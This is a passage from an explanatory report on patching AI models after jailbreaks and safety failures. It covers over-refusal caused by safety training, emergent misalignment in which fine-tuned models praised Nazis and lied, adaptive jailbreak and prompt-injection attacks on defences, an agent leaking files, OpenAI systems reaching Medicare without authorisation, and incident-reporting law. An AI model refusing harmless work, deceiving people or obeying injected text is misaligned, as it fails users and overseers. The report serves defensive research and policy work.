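Harmon and colleagues check each question separately, which is useful whichever result is right, because an average can hide losses. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 four-choice questions correctly both before and after a patch, but 60 right answers have become wrong and 60 wrong ones right. By their formula, lucky guesses would explain about 13 of the 60 lost answers, which leaves about 47 that the model probably knew before. If most of those concern one subject, such as network security, the patch has done damage that the total score doesn't show.

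### Needless refusals

Safety training often teaches a model to refuse requests because of their wording rather than their purpose. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training made two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resist over 90% of attacks, but models trained this way also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked toxic. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing even ordinary requests reached about 10% during early and middle training. Stopping a repair too soon can therefore leave harmless users with more refusals than finishing it would.

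Over-refusal occurs because each refusal in the training set makes the model more likely to refuse every request it processes in a similar way, and a harmless request can be very similar to a harmful one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives "inject", "drop" and "execute" as examples of words that can trigger refusal, though they are ordinary in database work. Harmless training examples containing such triggers reduced over-refusal much more than a general collection of harmless requests did, even with far fewer examples. Replay data is therefore unlikely to prevent over-refusal unless the repair set also includes harmless neighbours of the harmful requests.

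Stock phrases may contribute to needless refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes that when every refusal in the training data opens with the same sentence, the model links that sentence to surface wording in the request. If so, engineers could reduce needless refusals by rewriting only the answers in the training data.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger side effect of fine-tuning. They trained language models, including GPT-4o, to answer programming requests with code containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and the answers did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when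 the user in the training data had asked for insecure code for teaching, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

The largest replication so far supports the finding for GPT-4o but not for most open models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on secure or insecure code, twice each, and compared the results on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one run. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original study's 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

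Insecure code may simply be a weak trigger for misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial material raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty afterwards reduced this only to 20.8–24.2%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect occurs in many model families and sizes, but researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, and their experiments use data and models too different to test the explanations against each other.

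A repair set normally contains secure code and sensible refusals, so it should not have this effect if its labels are right. The danger comes from code with flaws that a scanner misses, attacks mislabelled as harmless, and examples planted by an attacker. Ordinary data would usually dilute these bad examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic substitute for full training, and that experimenters should mix in harmless data.

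Dubiński and colleagues tried that and found that the mixture could hide the problem. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures containing up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when a system prompt told the models to put their answers in Python code, the rate for a mixture with 20% insecure code rose to 22.3%. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code. The 67 mislabelled items that an automatic classifier might leave in the invented repair set would make up only about 1% of its 6,300 items, and these experiments don't show whether so few would do similar damage.

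Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Stopping early. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they could not examine, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. One large model that had stopped early still behaved like the fully trained one when they used hostile prompts.
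- Training on good examples afterwards. With 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, Dubiński and colleagues reduced misalignment almost to zero on the standard questions, but it was ten times as common, at 0.41%, with the coding prompt.
- Inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, then leaving it out when people use the model. The bad behaviour becomes tied to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that other prompts could also bring it back, including one telling the model to be direct and honest. A prompt about not fearing to offend politically correct people, close to the wording behind Grok's failure in July 2025, had an especially strong effect.
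- Choosing the ordinary data carefully. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences and got the best results by mixing in answers that an aligned model finds much more likely than a deliberately misaligned one does. They left out refusals, because too many of them made the model's other answers incoherent. A KL penalty also prevented misalignment, but it stopped the model from learning tasks very different from what it already did.

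Kaczér and colleagues measured misalignment with general questions, so their best method could still leave misaligned behaviour that appears only in particular contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in other settings, inoculation made two of six models more likely to follow explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour.

These results suggest that engineers testing a patch should ask the model general questions about honesty, violence and power in the format of the repair data as well as in plain conversation, which takes little extra work. If the repair set consists of coding requests, for instance, they can ask the model to answer as a Python string. They should also train a second copy of the model on the same amount of harmless data in the same format, to separate the effect of the repair examples from the effect of training itself.

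### The thresholds in China's standard

GB/T 45654-2025, a standard from the Standardization Administration of China, sets numerical thresholds for some of these tests. Its binding text requires at least 90% of a model's outputs to be free of all 31 listed risks. Its assessment guide, an appendix for reference, describes how to check this and adds two thresholds for refusals.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Threshold |
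|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outputs | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The provider should update all three banks at least monthly. The standard also requires a model to answer every question unless the question is obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal or unhealthy content.

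But these tests would miss many faults in a patch. The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, culture, history and similar subjects, along with gender, age, occupation and health. If a patch made a model refuse harmless questions about database security, the model could still pass. The 90% threshold also applies to the total score, so a model can pass despite failing completely on one risk. If 1,000 questions are spread evenly over 31 risks, each risk gets about 32. A patch that made every answer about one risk unacceptable would lower the total by about three percentage points, and a model that previously scored 98% would still pass. A provider should therefore add its own tests around the failure it has repaired.

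### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that engineers attack a patched model 300 times and every attack fails. If the true chance of success is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an attack fails in all 300 attempts against the patched model, the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that it works less than about 1% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. It therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success to show a rate below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show one below 0.01%.

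A sample of 300 is also small for checking the Chinese refusal thresholds. A model that refuses 285 of 300 questions scores exactly 95% and passes, but its true failure rate could be nearly 8% instead of 5%. A model with a true refusal rate of only 93% would pass about one test in ten by chance, so if a provider repeats the test until the model passes, the result is very weak evidence that the model meets the threshold.

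The larger problem is that attempts are seldom independent. If engineers write 30 rewordings of each of ten attacks, they have 300 prompts, but all 30 versions of an attack may succeed or fail together. In the worst case they have only ten independent results, and even if no attack succeeds, those results are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. Engineers therefore learn more from adding new kinds of attack than from adding rewordings. Even then, the calculation applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and a real attacker will look for a different one.

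Engineers also need large samples to detect small changes in the rate of needless refusals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, they need about 2,300 harmless requests for each version of the model. Giving both versions the same requests helps, because engineers can then examine every request on which the two differ.

### Trying the patch before users do

Past conversations can reveal faults that nobody thought to include in prepared tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which engineers remove identifying details from old conversations, cut each one off before the model's reply, have the new version write that reply, and check the results. They can also forecast the rate of misbehaviour after release and later compare it with the actual rate. If the forecast is wrong, they learn that their tests don't resemble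 real use.

Agents are harder to test this way because their actions have effects. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests giving the new version the tool results recorded in an old case and comparing its conclusions with the old ones at every step. This requires no live calls to outside systems, but if the new version tries to run a different search, the recorded result no longer fits. Simulated tools can respond to new actions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), about customer service agents, reports running 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and catching failed tool calls and a faulty server setting before they affected any customers. The simulation did not use real databases, so it could not show delays or lasting side effects.

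In shadow testing, the patched model receives copies of live requests while users continue to get the old model's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same practice for software that controls computer networks, where the system records the new controller's proposed actions without carrying them out. For an AI agent, engineers could log each email the patched version would have sent or file it would have deleted. Shadow testing uses current requests rather than old conversations, but the provider has to pay for two answers to each request. It also doesn't show how users would respond to the new answers.

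### Releasing it in stages

Only real use can show that, so the next step is to give the patched model to a small share of users. The plan below is for a hypothetical service that receives a million requests a day.

| Stage | Requests answered by the patched model | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow testing, one day | None | It proposes a forbidden action that the old version did not |
| 1% of users, two days | 20,000 | Refusals of harmless requests rise by half a percentage point |
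| 10% of users, three days | 300,000 | Staff confirm one serious harmful action caused by the patch |
| All users | A million a day | The original attack succeeds in more than 0.1% of daily tests |

Engineers should assign each account to one version, so that nobody switches models mid-conversation. Before the release, they should also write down the conditions for stopping it and decide who can act on them, because a team that has spent weeks on a repair will be tempted to explain away bad results. User ratings shouldn't be the only evidence, since they helped hide the fault in the GPT-4o update.

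Releasing a patch to 1% of users first is much more useful for finding side effects than for confirming the repair. If ten of the million daily requests are harmful, those users will send one about every ten days, so two days without an attack don't show whether the patch stops attacks. Staff have to keep attacking the live version themselves. A small release can also miss rare accidents. If 20,000 requests pass without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be 0.015%, or 150 mistakes a day once everyone has the patch.

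The stages take time, which is acceptable if containment is working. If people are still being harmed, the provider may have to shorten each stage to an hour or two and accept a higher risk of side effects.

### Keeping a way back and lifting restrictions

The previous model still has the flaw that the patch was meant to remove, so rolling back to it without its emergency filter would expose the flaw again. The rollback copy should therefore include the temporary restrictions that contained the problem.

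Engineers should lift temporary restrictions only after the patched model has reached all users. If both changes happen together and attacks start to succeed, they won't know whether the patch is weak or the restrictions had been blocking most of the attacks. Before lifting any restriction, they need to test the patched model privately with the emergency classifier off, because a classifier that blocks every attack leaves the patch untested.

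Developers can then keep the classifier running on live traffic, where it marks the requests it would have stopped but no longer blocks them. Staff review how the patched model handled the marked requests. If the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest properly, developers can switch the classifier off for a small group of users, then for everyone. They can restore disabled tools and features in the same way, one at a time.

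Some restrictions should stay. A narrower access token barely inconveniences users and limits the damage from undiscovered failures. A broad classifier inconveniences users more, as programmers found from the false alarms after Fable 5's return. The provider should therefore give each temporary restriction an owner and a review date. Otherwise, a restriction may remain for months after the repair because nobody is responsible for removing it.

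## Whether patching can keep pace with attackers

A patch can pass every test and still leave the model open to the next attack. Critics of patching say that each repair fixes one failure, or one family of failures, while thousands of people keep looking for others. They have good reason to expect more failures, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

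Defenders of patching reply that a model doesn't have to be unbreakable if jailbreaks are hard to find and soon stop working. Anthropic described this as its strategy for Fable 5, where it aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks quickly.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many defences have looked strong because researchers tested them with old attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this approach against 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original tests of most had reported rates near zero. Zhan and colleagues had earlier broken eight defences against prompt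 injection, each more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports similar results for agents that use the web. Adaptive attacks compromised two kinds of agent about 92% of the time, averaged over ten or more defences. On one of the agents, one defence let through 15.9% of ordinary attacks but 80.6% of attacks adapted to the defence. The lowest compromise rate under adaptive attacks was 69.8%.

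These results are strong evidence against any claim that a fixed defence will hold, but weaker evidence on whether patching can keep pace, because the defences stayed the same while the attackers improved. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, since they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break.

AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known technique, and over seven hours to develop a new technique that broke the later one. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of safeguards and to companies' efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks, but it didn't measure how much each contributed. Progress was much more limited outside biology.

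The effort needed to find a jailbreak can also fall suddenly. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. In February, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How a safety case counts patching

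A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a chosen level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the plan.

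The developer pays a red team, a group of testers acting as attackers, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how much time they spend evading the safeguards, then uses this equation:

p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q )

Here r is the number of requests the novice gets answered, Q is how many they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time they need to evade the safeguards. p_pre and p_post are the chances of causing the harm after a given time, without and with safeguards respectively. With safeguards, the novice has the same chance of success after the same number of answers but takes longer to get them. The safeguards reduce risk because some novices give up before then.

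Patching affects the estimate through E(r). In the example, the developer collects new jailbreaks from its classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme, and retrains the model and classifiers on them every 24 hours. Suppose a novice needs 90 answers, can get three a day, and takes 20 hours to find each jailbreak. Without patching, one jailbreak is enough for all the answers. If every jailbreak stops working after a day, the novice needs 30 of them, which take 600 hours to find. If the novice works ten hours a day, the whole plan takes 90 days instead of 32.

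Suppose ten novices a year start such a plan, five would persist for 32 days but only one for 90, and anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. Patching then cuts expected successes from 0.5 to 0.1 a year. These numbers are invented, but the developer's calculation works the same way.

An ordinary test would miss most of this benefit. A real novice has to buy materials and carry out each step before the next answer is useful, but a tester, who only has to send requests, could put all 90 to the model in an afternoon, before the daily patch. It would then look as if 20 hours of searching was enough. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch after 24 hours or after the model has answered N of a tester's requests, whichever comes first. N is the most answers a real user could benefit from in a day, and they use three as an example.

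The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of N. A novice who knows in advance what to ask could collect all 90 answers on the first day and use them over the next month, so daily patching would hardly slow that person down.

Successful jailbreaks may also be too rare in testing to show how well patching works. If so, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to different testers, which produces more cases to measure. The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Instead of banning testers, it tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get another.

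In AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, testing continues after release because new techniques appear and more people try them. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit, so responding within a month was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen within days.

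Daily patching is a demanding assumption. Sangfor's 16-hour process for updating a classifier shows that a filter can be patched daily. But retraining the main model every day would leave almost no time for a staged release, and each rushed patch could cause new faults.

### A simple exposure model

A provider can estimate how much misuse gets through before each fix with a simple multiplication:

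harmful uses per month = new jailbreaks per month × harmful uses per hour × hours until the fix

With two new jailbreaks a month and five harmful uses an hour:

- Fixed in 24 hours: 2 × 5 × 24 = 240 harmful uses a month
- Fixed in 72 hours: 2 × 5 × 72 = 720 harmful uses a month

In this model, halving the time it takes to fix a jailbreak helps exactly as much as halving the number of new ones, but this result depends heavily on three assumptions.

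Detection matters most. The hours count from when somebody first uses the jailbreak, not from when the provider hears of it. If attackers keep a jailbreak secret for a week and the fix then takes 24 hours, it works for 192 hours and the total is 2 × 5 × 192 = 1,920. Cutting the repair time to 12 hours would reduce this only to 1,800, so the provider would do better to focus on finding jailbreaks sooner. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have suggested that bounties for outside researchers could help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Their proposed clearinghouse would publish how long each fix takes, which would provide real repair times for this calculation.

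The model also assumes constant use, but use may jump when a technique becomes public. If a technique is used once an hour on the first day and ten times an hour afterwards, a 24-hour fix allows 48 harmful uses a month and a 72-hour fix allows 1,008. That is 21 times as many, compared with three times as many under constant use. If most of the misuse happens in the first few hours, even a 24-hour fix comes too late to prevent much of it.

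Finally, a patched jailbreak may work again after slight rewording. If half of them do, each for another 24 hours, and the same happens after every later patch, the total doubles from 240 to 480 hours. Training on imitations of each attack, as in *Rapid Response*, makes this less likely.

A poorly defended model may also face far more than two new jailbreaks a month. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using simple public techniques. If 30 a month came into use and each lasted a day, an average of one would be working at any time. Patching them one by one would achieve little, so the provider would need a repair that blocked many at once.

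If attackers find only two jailbreaks a month and each takes 24 hours to fix, the model is vulnerable for 48 hours in a 30-day month, or about 7% of the time. Such limited access would seriously disrupt a plan that needs the model's help every day, but someone who needs a single answer can wait for the next jailbreak.

### Why blocking 99% of attempts is not enough

Even when no new jailbreak has appeared, an attacker can keep retrying an existing one that a patch mostly blocks. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of attempts and for a stronger patch.

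| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the patch blocks 99% | If it blocks 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Account suspension makes those attempts harder. If the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker has a 4.9% chance of success per account (1 − 0.99⁵) and will need about 20 accounts on average. Opening that many is easy if each requires only an email address, but hard if each requires a different verified identity. Providers close accounts in large numbers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and these were only some of its bans. The number doesn't show how many of the banned users later returned.

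Suspending accounts is much less useful against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the provider and the accounts running the hijacked agents belong to the victims. If 100 people's agents read the same malicious page, each with an independent 1% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one obeys is again 63%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose that 1 wording in 100 always works and the other 99 always fail. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who finds the wording that works can reuse it until the next patch and share it with others.

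Attackers also learn from failure, so a later attempt may have a better chance than an earlier one. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks lasting up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on a model's own judgement failed almost completely after 247 to 277 rounds, though they would have looked secure in a 200-round test.

In the same study, a filter on the model's output let no protected information through in 15,000 attacks. A filter can check for a known secret much more easily than it can judge whether chemistry advice is dangerous, but the result still supports putting a separate check after the model, so that an attacker has to defeat both. *Beyond Pattern Matching* makes a similar case for combining detectors that work in different ways, arguing that a slightly better version of one detector is seldom harder for an adaptive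 attacker to evade.

### Retraining more broadly or withholding the capability

Broader retraining tries to reduce the number of new jailbreaks as well as how long each one works. OpenAI's hardening of Atlas was a step in this direction because it searched for a whole class of attacks. In the simple model, cutting new jailbreaks from two a month to one would halve the exposure. But retraining takes longer than a patch and changes more of the AI model's behaviour, so it is more likely to cause over-refusal and other side effects. It also offers no guarantee against adaptive attackers. A provider that keeps patching the same kind of failure has good reason to retrain, using patches to limit the harm in the meantime.

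A third option is to withhold the dangerous capability. A provider can restrict the model to trusted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways to keep it out. Developers can remove dangerous material before training, but the model may lose useful knowledge because much of that material has legitimate uses. Trying to erase the knowledge after training is cheaper, but researchers have recovered it from models treated with current methods. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open protein models was effective and selective, though further training might undo it.

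Withholding a model is the better choice when one answer, or a few days of access, could cause a catastrophe. Patching is better suited to harms that take longer and leave signs the provider can detect. For most cybersecurity work, withholding the model would also deprive defenders of help finding and fixing flaws, which strengthens the case for keeping it available and patching it quickly.

Both strategies mainly delay attackers. AISI expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, and argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay misuse while society prepares. In cybersecurity the delay may be short. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once attackers can download a model with the same ability, they don't need to get past the provider's patches.

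## Reporting to authorities and users

A provider may have to report a security problem long before it has a patch. The shortest deadlines expire within hours, when staff may know only that something has gone wrong. Most reporting rules apply only after harm has occurred, so a provider may have no legal duty to report a serious jailbreak that nobody has used yet.

### Deadlines in China, the EU and the United States

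China has two sets of binding rules. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public. Under article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop producing and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as "model optimization training", and report to the authorities. If a user is doing something illegal, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report. The standard GB/T 45654-2025 also includes retraining a faulty model.

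The second set of rules covers cybersecurity incidents and has been in force since 1 November 2025. Companies must report incidents in the top three of four severity levels, according to *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. These include incidents that expose the personal information of more than a million people or cause direct losses of over 5 million yuan (about $715,000).

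Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose failures could affect society as a whole. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets reporting deadlines in days for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but according to the Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

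California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the largest models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures, article 14 | Illegal content, or illegal activity by a user | No fixed number of hours | The departments in charge | 10 million yuan for failing to stop or report illegal content, plus closure |
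| China, incident-reporting rules | A cybersecurity incident in the top three severity levels | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the supervising department and police | Set by other laws, such as 2 million yuan for most operators' security failures |
| EU AI Act, article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
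| EU Code of Practice | The same, for companies that have signed | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | No separate fine |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
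| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the Chinese incident rules, a company can first report only the basic facts (what happened, when, how bad it is and what staff have done so far) and add the cause and the attacker's route later. It must submit a final report within 30 days of finishing its response. Companies that have signed the EU code must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Their reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective measures, which will be hard for a provider that kept poor logs.

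Lawyers disagree about which incidents companies must report in China. Zhong Lun says that companies need not report incidents at the lowest severity level, and Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) says the same. But Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* says the four-hour deadline covers every incident. Under that interpretation, the severity levels would still determine how quickly provincial officials must pass a report to the national regulator. Until the regulator settles the point, a cautious provider would report even minor incidents within four hours.

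On 1 January 2026, China raised the maximum fine for ordinary network operators that neglect their security duties from 100,000 to 2 million yuan, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Failing to stop, delete, record or report illegal content normally carries a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. In the worst cases, the fine can reach 10 million yuan and the authorities can close the business, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026).

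A company that fears punishment for an incident may not report it. The Chinese rules partly address this by allowing a lighter penalty, or none, for an operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, reduced the harm and reported on time. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice.

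### Failures that fall between the rules

California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 fits none of the four kinds. It probably wasn't a serious incident under EU law either, because nobody had used it to cause harm.

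Suppose that hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak the private files of 1.2 million people in China, France and California. If more than a million of those people are in China, the provider has four hours to tell the Chinese regulator. In the EU, it has five days if the leak counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and possibly 15 if it counts only as a violation of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 requires a report only if the leak also leads to one of the four kinds of incident. Ordinary data-protection laws may still apply in all three places, but they cover the exposed files, not the weakness in the model.

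The EU distinction between five and 15 days is hard to apply here because no outsider broke into the provider's systems and the agent misused permission it already had to read the files. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only the separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems and expressly excludes the duty for general-purpose models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons for the United States from nine safety-critical industries, makes a similar distinction. It covers harm that models cause but excludes incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, and prompt injection involves both.

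Rules specific to AI services might handle such cases better. TC260's emergency guidelines list ten kinds of incident, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Chinese bodies have also submitted a draft on managing these incidents to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards (ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026)), but neither the guidelines nor the draft is law.

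### OpenAI's late notice in the Medicare case

OpenAI's systems gained access to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, in June 2026. The company discovered this in August, told the government on 10 September and admitted it publicly in October.

The government therefore learned of the discovery 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it happened. OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline like New York's, and would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it made the discovery on or after 26 August. But New York's law was not yet in force, and California's covers improper access to a government system only if the access also leads to one of the four kinds of incident the law lists. OpenAI could therefore have been slow without breaking either law.

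The longer delay may have come before anyone at OpenAI knew about the access. At least one month, and possibly three, passed between the access and its discovery. None of the deadlines in the table would have shortened this delay, because they start when a provider learns of an incident. Better monitoring of agents' actions would have helped more than a stricter deadline. The public found out at least three weeks after the government did.

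### How China audits the emergency clause

The assessment guide for GB/T 45654-2025 describes how to check section 5.3 b, the clause on emergency measures and targeted fine-tuning. Assessors read the provider's documents and look for three things:

- methods for regular monitoring and evaluation
- emergency management measures for the model
- records of monitoring and of how staff handled security problems

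The provider passes if all three are there, along with documents on monitoring users' input for attacks. Assessors don't have to reproduce an old failure or try the repaired model. The guide has no test of whether staff acted promptly, and it doesn't mention fine-tuning here. A provider whose records show a jailbreak report on Monday, a filter change on Tuesday and a closed case on Wednesday would pass even if the jailbreak still worked on Thursday.

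Other parts of the guide are more demanding. Assessors check protection against copyright infringement by typing test questions into the live service. For the clause on safety during training, they expect the records to include test results. The drafters could have asked for something similar here, such as rerunning ten past failures chosen by the assessor.

Clause 5.4 partly makes up for this by requiring a new safety assessment after every "important" update. Assessors again check only that the records exist, and the standard doesn't define "important", so a provider could decide that a small repair doesn't count. Even a full reassessment uses general question banks, and a model can meet their thresholds while still having the fault that the patch was meant to remove.

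The standard is also not mandatory. The T in GB/T stands for the Chinese word for "recommended", while mandatory national standards have the prefix GB alone. Many providers still have good reason to follow it. Under the Interim Measures, services that could shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. According to its introduction, the standard supports the filing, testing and evaluation of such services, so a provider that ignores it may find it harder to get approval. A provider that fails to correct illegal content also breaks the Interim Measures, which are binding.

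The problem with the emergency clause is that its audit is easy to pass, whereas the translators doubted that anyone could enforce the standard's stricter rules. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and Sangfor helped draft the standard. Their experience probably made it more practical, but they also have an interest in audits that don't slow down their releases. Written records are still useful, because a provider needs them to show what it did about earlier problems, and a regulator investigating a later accident could compare them with what happened.

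### Who can order a withdrawal

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It may ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a systemic risk found in an official evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026). The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

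The article says "request", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* accordingly describes these as measures the office can require. It calls restriction, withdrawal or recall the most extreme case, although the AI Act article requires only that they be "necessary and appropriate".

The AI Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These dialogues give officials time to understand the technical evidence, which was in dispute throughout the Fable 5 suspension. They are less suitable for an emergency, and Article 93 sets no timetable for urgent cases.

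The US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within a day. The order barred only foreign nationals, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American attacker could have kept using the same jailbreak. Export controls are fast, but they are poorly suited to a fault that is equally dangerous no matter who uses the model, such as the one in GPT-4o.

Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to make corrections or if the case is serious. The national internet regulator can have other agencies block access to services based abroad. California's law provides for fines but not for withdrawing a model.

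### What Anthropic promised the US government

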